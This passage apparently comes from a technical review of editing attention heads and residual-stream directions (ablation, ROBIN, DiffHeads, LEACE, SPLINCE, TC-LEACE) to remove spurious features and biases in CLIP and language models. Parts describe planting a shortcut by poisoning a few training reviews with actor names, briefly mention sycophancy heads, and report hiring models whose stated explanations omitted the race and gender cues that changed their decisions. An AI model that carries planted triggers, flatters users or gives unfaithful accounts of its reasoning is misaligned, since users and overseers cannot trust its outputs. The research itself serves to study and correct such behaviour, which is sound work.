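Ablating heads can improve CLIP even when the goal isn't to remove a bias. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, tested this mainly on retrieval, which is finding the image that matches a caption or the caption that matches an image. They suppressed a head by multiplying its attention to image patches by 0.1 and rescaling the weights, which shifts its attention to the class token.

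In a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads, suppressing the one head whose suppression helped most raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing every head whose suppression had helped on its own raised it to 82.5%, and on a separate test set recall rose from 81.1% to 82.6%. Lin and colleagues then searched for the best set of heads to suppress in the original CLIP models, and effective sets usually contained 30% to 40% of all heads. When the search included ImageNet examples, suppressing the heads it found raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

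An accuracy gain after ablation is therefore poor evidence that the edit removed a spurious feature. The gain of 0.42 points in Yasser and colleagues' gender experiment is smaller than these general improvements. Removing spurious cues may account for part of the general improvements, since Lin and colleagues suggest that some harmful heads carry such cues, but they chose the heads without information about any particular cue. Suppressing the heads also made ViT-B worse on images of computer code, calculations and text for translation, where it ranked the right image first for 14.6% of captions, down from 17.1%.

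Separate results for each group can help distinguish the explanations. Removing a background signal should help mismatched images and hurt matched ones, whereas removing noise should help both. With Locate-Then-Correct, the margins rose for both groups in the two larger models, which doesn't look like the effect of removing a background signal alone. The strengthened class heads probably account for the gain on matched images. Yasser and colleagues' results fit the removal of a specific signal better, because results improved for female doctors and worsened for nurses, and switching off random heads from the same layers did not reduce bias.

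### MLP blocks and indirect routes

TextSpan, Locate-Then-Correct and Yasser and colleagues' method all edit a head's contribution to the final sum, but later layers still receive the head's original output. Backup heads therefore have no missing signal to respond to, which makes the effect easy to predict. However, if a head in layer 21 passes background information to a head in layer 23, that information still reaches the model's answer through the second head.

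These methods also leave the MLP blocks unedited. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing the blocks' direct contributions with their averages lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by at most 3.2 points. But that figure is an average over 1,000 classes, so it is weak evidence about whether the blocks bias CLIP towards "landbird" when the background is a forest. Repeating the test on Waterbirds and comparing the four groups would answer this more directly.

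MLP neurons can also affect the answer through later attention heads. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt traced these effects to the image vector, described them in words and used the descriptions to generate images that mislead CLIP. If earlier neurons combine trees and undergrowth into a "forest" signal, several late heads may use it, and ablating one head would leave the signal available to the others. Editing the neurons would remove the signal from all these heads at once, but also from any task that needs it.

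## Editing attention heads in language models

An edit is easiest to judge when the experimenters know exactly what the spurious feature is. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one in film reviews. They replaced actors' names in a small share of the training reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to label each review as positive or negative.

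Each test review came in three versions that differed only in the actor's name. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Review | Original actor | Actor who matches the label | Actor who contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 87.4 | 33.4 |

The misleading actor lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, although only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name. At 1%, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading actor. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, and only 80% of those had the expected label, the misleading actor still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

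### From a name to a label

Eshuijs and colleagues located the components responsible with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the experimenter also chooses which later components receive the changed activation. They took 200 positive reviews that named the negative actor and patched in activations from copies that had a random name of the same gender and length instead. Three late heads, which they call "label heads", had the largest direct effects on the answer, and head 2 in layer 11 had the largest of all. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards a label when that name was present.

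The MLP blocks, especially the one in the first layer, influenced the answer by changing the input to the label heads, but had almost no direct effect. The MLP blocks probably retrieve features of the actor at the name's tokens, which the label heads then carry to the last token, where they push the answer towards one label. To test this, Eshuijs and colleagues copied the activations along this route from reviews naming the negative actor into reviews with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when the negative actor's name itself was used, so the route carries a little over half of the name's effect.

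In GPT-2, a token cannot receive information from later tokens, so the vector at the name contains nothing about what the reviewer wrote after it. A head that reads this vector is pushing towards a label before the rest of the review has had any influence. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) traces such a push back to individual words. A head's output is a sum over token positions, so its contribution to the difference between the two answers also splits into one term per token:

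$$\mathrm{HTA}_s = A^{l,r}_{T,s}\,\big\langle u_A - u_B,\; W_O^{l,r} W_V^{l,r}\, x_s \big\rangle$$

Here $T$ is the last token, $s$ is the token being scored, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output vectors for the two labels. The score combines how much the head attends to a token with the output the head produces from it. A token with an attention weight of 0.5 still scores zero if that output favors neither label.

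Switching off the heads linked to the shortcut reduced the damage done by the misleading actor from about 30 points to 6, with little effect on the rest of the classification. The reduction is a larger share of the effect than the patching test accounted for, probably because switching off a head removes everything it reads, including information that never passed through the first MLP block.

### Zeroing, scaling and partial removal

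Zeroing a head removes its entire output. Scaling multiplies the output by a chosen number, and partial removal deletes only a few directions from the output.

*Bias A-head?* (2023) tested zeroing attention heads in BERT, an early language model. Zeroing the three heads with the highest gender-bias scores reduced bias and left language understanding about as good as before. Zeroing the three with the most negative scores increased bias, as did zeroing random heads. Zeroing all 45 heads with a positive score seriously damaged language understanding, evidently because many of them also contribute to it.

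In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) multiply the outputs of selected attention heads by a single number. They represent a concept as a vector and select the 3 to 10 heads whose outputs have the highest average cosine similarity to it on examples of the concept. Because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, a head with small outputs can rank as high as one with large outputs.

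The clearest result in a language model came from multiplying five heads in Gemma-2-2B by −1, which reduced the share of French questions that it answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. A factor of −1 reverses a head's contribution, which is more drastic than zeroing it. The same edit to heads for "San Francisco" removed more than that city's name, since the model then listed New York City, London and Chicago when asked for cities in California.

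Su and colleagues amplified five "reasoning" heads in Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 1.4, which raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.61% to 85.44%, or about 11 more problems out of 1,319. Amplifying five heads in Gemma-7B by 1.2 raised accuracy from 54.36% to 56.71%. They chose the factors by trying several, and they used 100 of the test questions, without the answers, to find the heads. In a vision transformer, scaling three heads reduced accuracy on a chosen ImageNet class to zero, while the model could still recognise most other classes. This shows how much a few heads can control, but the experiment suppressed a core feature, and a spurious feature may be harder to separate from the rest.

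Halving an attention head's output doesn't necessarily have half the effect of removing the head. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that halving or doubling the outputs of selected heads changed a model's behaviour only weakly and inconsistently, although removing such heads had a large effect. A head may therefore matter even if scaling it down changes nothing.

Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, applied a softer edit to heads whose attention correlates with a bias score. They multiply the weights that produce a head's queries, keys and values by $1-\alpha$. In a model such as Llama, this multiplies the values by $1-\alpha$ and the scores that determine attention by $(1-\alpha)^2$, so the head writes less and also spreads its attention more evenly. The bias score for a prompt is

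$$\sum_o P_{\text{full}}(o)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{full}}(o)}{P_{\text{question}}(o)}$$

where $o$ runs over the possible answers, and the two probabilities come from the prompt with and without its context. If each set of probabilities adds up to one, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures any influence of the context on the answer, including legitimate evidence. Hossain and colleagues report up to 37% less bias on BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes, but they fine-tuned the models after scaling the heads, so the reduction is not due to scaling alone.

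### Removing a bias subspace with ROBIN

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, introduced ROBIN, which removes four directions from each selected head's output and leaves the rest in place. ROBIN uses 1,584 pairs of sentences from WinoBias that differ only in gendered pronouns.

The first stage ranks the heads. For each sentence, ROBIN computes the model's confidence $p$ in the pronoun, using the geometric mean if there are several. It then takes the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to each head's attention weights and records the gradient's length, $g_h$. Averaging $g_h$ over all sentences gives $G_h$, and averaging $g_h^2$ gives $C_h$, which is more sensitive to heads that respond strongly to only a few sentences. After rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which $z$ denotes, the ranking score is

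$$F_h = z(G_h) + z(C_h)$$

The second stage finds what to remove from the top heads. For up to 400 pairs, ROBIN averages a head's output over the changed pronouns in each sentence and subtracts one sentence's average from the other's. The resulting difference vectors $d^{(i)}$ become the rows of a matrix $D_h$. A singular value decomposition, $D_h = U\Sigma V^\top$, then gives perpendicular directions in order of how much of the differences they account for. ROBIN keeps the first four as the rows of $V_h$. Of all possible sets of four perpendicular unit vectors, this one maximises

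$$\sum_i \big\| V_h\, d^{(i)} \big\|^2$$

The sum does not depend on the sign of any difference, so it does not matter which sentence in a pair contains "he". When the model runs on new text, ROBIN replaces the head's output $x_h$, taken just before the output matrix, with

$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^\top V_h\, x_h$$

The product $V_h x_h$ gives the output's four coordinates along the unwanted directions, and multiplying by $V_h^\top$ turns them back into a vector to subtract. A head in these models has 64 dimensions, so the edit leaves 60 unchanged. Jahan measured a slowdown of 7% to 11% with 20 edited heads. Multiplying the head's output matrix by $I - V_h^\top V_h$ beforehand would have the same effect without the extra step.

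The table compares ROBIN with zeroing, each applied to 20 heads. The heads for zeroing come from the ranking by $G_h$. The gap is the average difference in $p$ between the two sentences in a pair, in percentage points. Language-modelling loss is perplexity, or a similar measure for the BERT models, on ordinary text. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, zeroing | Gap, ROBIN | Loss, unedited | Loss, zeroing | Loss, ROBIN |
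|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

The two edits reduced the gap by similar amounts, but ROBIN raised the loss by at most 7.2%, whereas zeroing nearly doubled it in DistilBERT and more than doubled it in DistilGPT-2. The choice of heads explains little of this difference, because the rankings shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads in every model. Most of the increase from zeroing therefore came from removing parts of the heads' outputs that had little to do with the pronouns.

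It is less certain that ROBIN removed a stereotype. The gap is a difference between probabilities, so it also shrinks when the model becomes less confident about both pronouns. If an edit lowers the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1, the gap halves from 40 to 20 percentage points, but one pronoun is still three times as likely as the other. The four directions separate "he" from "she", and a model also needs this information to track who a pronoun refers to, so editing them could damage that ability. Such damage would raise the loss on ordinary text only slightly, because most words there are not pronouns.

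Jahan used the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. The independent check was StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. ROBIN moved the overall score away from 50 in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Jahan regards this benchmark as unreliable and bases no claim on it. A control that removed four random directions from the same heads would show whether the smaller gap depends on the chosen directions.

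### What a bias score measures

Even a well-designed edit fails if the scores select the wrong heads. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested this for DiffHeads, a method developed for chat models in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song et al., 2025).

DiffHeads asks questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. One version of the prompt requests a direct answer and another asks the model to think step by step. A second language model labels each answer as fair or unfair, and a refusal to choose counts as fair. Each head then receives a score on the fair answers and another on the unfair ones:

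$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\Big[\big\langle W_O^h\, x_{h,t},\; \bar{v}\big\rangle\Big]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $\bar{v}$ is a reference vector averaged from the answer's own tokens, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The method zeroes heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. Han and colleagues report that this lowered the share of unfair direct answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. They describe the effect on other abilities as minimal, but Llama lost 4.2 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on a general knowledge test.

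Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models and again found the behaviour that motivated DiffHeads. The models chose a group much more often when answering directly than when thinking step by step (80% compared with 23% in Qwen). Alam then built a second map of head scores that ignored fairness and compared only long answers with short ones. Its correlation with the fairness map was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose, which would explain the correlation. The heads seemed to respond to the length of an answer instead of its bias.

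An experiment then contradicted this explanation. Alam added two prompts to the original two, one asking for a long explanation and the other for a single short sentence, so that long unfair answers and short fair ones also occurred. With the prompt held fixed, the correlation between head score and length was −0.68 for direct answers, +0.22 for step-by-step answers, −0.28 for long explanations and −0.03 for short sentences. The correlation between head score and the unfairness label was positive under all four prompts. Length had looked important mainly because the prompts differed in average length and head score.

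The prompt explained 64% of the variation in scores, more than length (43%) or the fairness label (27%) alone. Scores were high for the shortest and longest answers but low for those in between, a pattern that a head responding to length could not produce. The four prompts also differ in wording and requested format, so the experiment cannot show which of these properties matters.

Another problem with the fairness label is that it agreed with the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 one-sentence answers. An unfair answer must name the chosen group, while a short refusal is usually something like "character doesn't depend on gender", which names neither group. A head that responded only to words such as "men" would therefore score almost the same as a head that produced stereotypes. Alam measured this overlap only for one-sentence answers, and longer refusals have room to name both groups.

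ROBIN avoids the problem of length because its paired sentences differ only in the pronoun. But this means that a head that simply represents grammatical gender also scores highly. Alam points out that this is the same ambiguity in another form.

### Ablating the bias heads

Alam then zeroed the selected heads at every token and tested the models on 80 new questions. The definition of DiffHeads doesn't specify which layer the reference vector comes from, so Alam used two sets of ten heads for each model. The unfair share excludes answers that fit neither category.

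| Model | Source of reference vector | Unfair share, unedited | Unfair share, edited | Unclassifiable answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen | Same layer as the head | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama | Same layer as the head | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

Only the last edit lowered the share of unfair answers, and it did so by damaging the model, which gave unclassifiable answers to 31% of the questions. Counting those answers as not unfair would lower the edited model's share further, to 40%. Han and colleagues calculate unfairness over all prompts, so unclassifiable answers could lower the unfairness they report.

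To check whether the experiment behind the null result could have detected an effect, Alam zeroed the opposite set, the heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. This turned 8 fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and made no unfair answers fair. A second selection, which shared only two or three of its ten heads with the first, gave similar results. The procedure can therefore find heads that support refusals, even though it did not find heads whose removal makes answers fairer.

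Random sets of ten heads from the same layers produced unfair shares between 64% and 100% in Qwen and between 60% and 89% in Llama, even after Alam excluded sets that broke the model. Two of the nine usable random sets in Qwen significantly increased refusals, which is what DiffHeads is meant to do. Comparison with a single random set, the usual control in this literature, could therefore make almost any selection of heads look good or bad.

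Alam's replication is much smaller than the original, using 60 questions to find the heads instead of 2,516. It also used compressed models and a rule-based labeller. Han and colleagues reported a reduction of about half in Llama, which is larger than the change from any usable random set in Alam's experiment, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Better head selection, damaged answers or different labelling could each explain it. Alam does not argue that bias is absent from attention heads, only that this procedure has not located it there.

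### Shortcuts under experimental control

The actor experiment largely escapes Alam's objection. Eshuijs and colleagues changed only the name, so neither length nor prompt could explain the result. Their heads may respond to nothing more than a particular word, but this is not a problem because that word is the spurious feature, whereas a gendered pronoun carries grammatical information that the model needs. They also measured success by accuracy on the review's true label, which was independent of the measure used to find the heads and would fall if the output were broken.

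In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) planted a bias in a language model to find attention heads that might also carry real biases. They added one new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vectors, on 500 paragraphs that attached a stereotype to an unnamed country. They then selected the heads that contributed most to the stereotyped answer. These heads carry much of the planted association. Copying 30 heads' activations from the model with the planted token into the original Llama-3.2-3B raised its stereotype score from 1.34 to 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.00 for the model with the planted token.

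The evidence is weaker for stereotypes about real countries. Zeroing 12 heads identified using only the planted token lowered the stereotype score in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.49 to 1.14, but zeroing random heads lowered it to 1.22, or 77% as much. In the other four models, zeroing random heads lowered the score 30% to 44% as much as zeroing the identified heads. A language model assigned these scores, so they could also fall because the edited model wrote vaguer or poorer text. The full method scored better, but Islam and colleagues combined it with a prompt that warns against stereotypes. Zeroing the heads also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by up to 5 points.

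A planted shortcut may also be unusually easy to find. The shortcut Eshuijs and colleagues planted for GPT-2 to learn was two names in a few reviews, whereas a stereotype in ordinary training data appears in many forms and may depend on more heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes three heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that can substitute for one another. Another influential head looked ordinary on all six measures of its attention pattern, and only ablation revealed its influence.

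Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used a controlled test to study a shortcut they had not planted. Their model, Laya, reads a text and chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. The description should determine the choice, but when Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 58.8% of 951 questions.

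Ablating any single head changed this rate by at most 8.8 points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effects. Blocking specific connections worked much better. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed before it. On a sample of 320 questions, preventing each marker from attending to its own option's name in four middle layers reduced the shortcut rate from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. This edit affects every head in the four layers but blocks only attention to the name, so the markers can still attend to the description.

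Khan and colleagues also retrained Laya on examples in which some names were random or attached to the wrong description. The retrained model followed the name on only 10.9% of the questions. When they blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions, the rate in models trained this way returned to 56–58%. Retraining had left the route from the name intact and strengthened the competing route from the description.

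## Removing a direction from the residual stream of a trained model

Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's coordinate along a unit vector $v$ includes everything they add in that direction. Setting this coordinate to a constant removes all their contributions at once, including those of backup heads and neurons whose separate effects are too small to rank. This is an advantage for shortcuts spread over many heads, like the one in Laya. The engineer has to find $v$ instead of the individual heads and neurons, and the edit also deletes anything else the model represents along $v$.

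### Estimating the direction

The usual estimate is a difference of means. The engineer runs the model on inputs with and without the feature, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad v = \delta / \|\delta\|$$

The alternative is to train a linear probe to predict the feature and use its weight vector. If both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which usually differs from $\delta$. The probe gives less weight to noisy coordinates, and it can also use coordinates that carry no information about the feature but help cancel noise.

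Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a water background raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is then $\delta = (1, 0)$, but the probe's weights are proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves a mean difference of about $(0.39, 0.49)$, which is 62% of the original length and which a new probe can still detect. Projecting out $\delta$ leaves only the second coordinate, whose mean is the same for both backgrounds. The difference of means is therefore the better direction for removing the feature, although the probe's direction is better for reading it.

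The choice of examples matters as much as the formula. If waterbirds and landbirds were equally common in the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the pictures with water and 5% of those with land would show a waterbird. The difference of means between the two backgrounds would then contain the whole effect of the background plus 0.9 times the effect of the bird, and removing it would damage the core feature. Computing the difference separately for each kind of bird and averaging the two results cancels the bird's effect. However, the waterbird difference, which makes up half of the average, depends on the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land.

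### Layers, positions and replacement values

Once the engineer has a direction, the edit at a given layer and position is

$$z \rightarrow z - \big(\langle z, v\rangle - b\big)\, v$$

Setting $b = 0$ gives the projection described earlier. Setting $b$ to the average coordinate, or to the midpoint between the two groups, removes the same information but changes the activations less. If the groups have average coordinates of 48 and 52, projection moves a typical activation by about 50 units, while replacing the coordinate with the midpoint moves it by about 2.

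After an edit in an early layer, later layers can write the feature back. An attention head can copy it from a token position that the edit did not cover. An MLP neuron can detect a second copy in another direction, or a nonlinear trace of the feature, and write along $v$ again. Editing in a late layer avoids this, but earlier layers may already have used the feature. By the last layer, a bird classifier may have converted "forest" into evidence for "landbird", and removing the background direction does not remove that evidence.

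Editing every layer and position covers both cases, but each edit changes the inputs to the layers above it, so directions estimated in the unedited model may no longer be the right ones to remove. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) therefore start at the first layer and estimate each edit from activations that already reflect the edits to earlier layers. They call this procedure concept scrubbing.

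### Iterative projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is an older method that relies on probes. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and continues until no probe succeeds. If $w_i$ is the unit-length weight vector of the probe trained in round $i$, each round computes

$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \langle z_i, w_i\rangle\, w_i$$

The two-coordinate example shows why one round is rarely enough. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech categories from the activations of BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of its 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), deleted 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the information, with INLP doing the most damage in layer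 6 and LEACE in layer 11. The loss of 360 dimensions could easily explain INLP's result.

LEACE relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because replacing each activation with its group's mean never increases the classifier's expected loss. When the means are equal, this replacement gives every input the same prediction, so the original classifier cannot beat a constant guess.

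Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the feature, and $W^+$ undoes the whitening. For a feature with two values, the formula simplifies to

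$$r(z) = z - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance over all inputs. This version combines the two estimates of the direction. The fraction measures the feature along the probe's direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the edit subtracts the result along the difference of means. In the example above, with equal numbers in each group, replacing the first coordinate with its mean changes the activations by an average squared distance of 1.25. LEACE changes them by 0.61, because it keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts.

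The extra precision matters in deep networks. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A similar eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. An engineer using only that eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

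### What LEACE does not guarantee

The theorem covers only linear classifiers trained with a convex loss. Suppose that pictures with land all have a coordinate of 0, and that half of those with water have −1 and half have +1. The means are equal, so logistic regression can't use the coordinate to tell the groups apart, but two neurons that compute its absolute value can separate them perfectly. A linear threshold set by hand at 0.5 would also classify three quarters of the pictures correctly if the groups were the same size. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The MLP blocks after the edited layer are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the feature.

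*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much nonlinear information remains after LEACE is applied to image vectors from four vision models. The tests used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute on new photographs with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The linear result is slightly above chance because LEACE makes the class means exactly equal only on the data used to fit it.

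Two groups can also have equal means overall but different means within a class. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using a classifier that predicts a person's profession from BERT's final vector. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The edited vectors probably still differed between men and women within a profession, and the refitted classifier could use those differences.

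### When the spurious and task directions overlap

Let the spurious direction be $s = (1, 0)$ and the task direction $t = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that the classifier's score is $\langle t, z\rangle$. Projecting out $s$ turns $t$ into $(0, 0.8)$. A unit of task signal used to raise the score by 1, and now it raises the score by

$$\langle (0.6,\, 0.8),\, (0,\, 0.8)\rangle = 0.64$$

so 64% of the task signal is left. The edit can still be worthwhile. If a waterbird contributes $t$, a lake adds $2s$ and a forest subtracts $2s$, then the scores before the edit are 2.2 on the lake and −0.2 in the forest. Afterwards both are 0.64. The classifier now gets the forest picture right but has a much smaller margin on the lake.

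Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed a projection, SPLINCE, to avoid this loss. Like LEACE, it makes the feature's group means equal. It also requires the covariance between the activations and the task label to stay the same. With $\Sigma_{zf}$ for the activations' covariance with the spurious feature and $\Sigma_{zy}$ for their covariance with the task label, the projection $P$ must satisfy

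$$P\,\Sigma_{zf} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{zy} = \Sigma_{zy}$$

Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations least. In the example, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it maps $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(0.75\,z_2,\, z_2)$. This sends $s$ to zero and leaves $t$ unchanged, so the score keeps 100% of the task signal.

But the noise also grows. If the second coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the score has noise of 1.25 after SPLINCE and 0.8 after ordinary projection. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.8 in both cases. Holsteg and colleagues prove more generally that if an engineer refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. SPLINCE can help when the classifier stays fixed, as the output layer of a language model usually does, or when refitting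 includes a penalty.

The language-model test used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for factual gender, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect. All edits are to the last layer, without refitting.

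| Model | Stereotype, unedited | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLINCE | Factual, unedited | Factual, LEACE | Factual, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype's effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect in Llama 3, but in the two Llama 2 models it made that effect more than 50% larger than in the unedited models. This increase may come from the same stretching as in the example. On biographies, where a penalised classifier had to recognise professors, SPLINCE had better worst-group accuracy than LEACE when profession and gender were strongly associated. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where the edit can distort the activations too much.

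### Erasing within each class

Keeping the task's covariance does not resolve the conflict that arises when a spurious feature is strongly associated with the label. He and colleagues describe this conflict using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that relies on the tube may miss untreated patients. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

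Suppose a linear score gives every collapsed lung $d$ points more than a healthy one. The average for images with a tube would then be $0.77d$ higher than for images without one, only because more of those patients have a collapsed lung. LEACE and SPLINCE both force the two averages to be equal, so every image with a tube loses $0.77d$. A collapsed lung with a tube ends up only $0.23d$ above a healthy lung without one. He and colleagues prove that when the task and the feature are associated, making the overall means equal always either removes the linear task signal or leaves the feature readable among images with the same diagnosis.

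Their alternative, TC-LEACE, estimates the tube's effect separately in images with and without a collapsed lung and removes both directions. The average vectors of images with and without a tube may still differ, but only as much as the two groups' different rates of collapsed lung imply. The table shows the AUROC of classifiers retrained after each edit on vectors from RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays.

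| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier, images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss for linear classifiers and hid the tube as well as LEACE did within each diagnosis, though neither method hid it completely. The unedited vectors gave the best result in the second row, which matters most for patients who have not had treatment. A tube cannot mislead the classifier on images that have none, so the edit can only make its results worse on those images.

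TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong association between the two attributes. On CelebA, it clearly reduced the loss only for the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, and it did slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest third. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of the two attributes. Only about 100 images in the fitting data showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

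### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested direction removal on language models that decide which job applicants to interview. They took 111 real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two versions of the same résumés. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averages over the four.

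The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, and bias was below 2% in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, the race gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Race and gender never appeared in the explanations models gave for their decisions, even when changing the applicant's name had reversed the outcome.

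For each layer, Karvonen and Marks estimated one direction for race and one for gender from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. They averaged activations over all token positions, subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to unit length. They then applied the midpoint version of the edit along both directions, at every layer and token position. Bias fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all.

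The edit also worked when the résumé did not state a race but listed an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown. This is good evidence that the directions represent more than particular names, because the artificial scenarios did not involve colleges. However, a probe could still detect race after the edit, because dividing by the standard deviations rotates each direction away from the difference of means, and the projection therefore leaves some of that difference. The experiment shows that the models relied less on the feature, which is what matters for hiring decisions.

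The table shows the costs in percent. MMLU is the general knowledge test mentioned earlier, and the interview rates are for realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, edited | Interview rate, unedited | Interview rate, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
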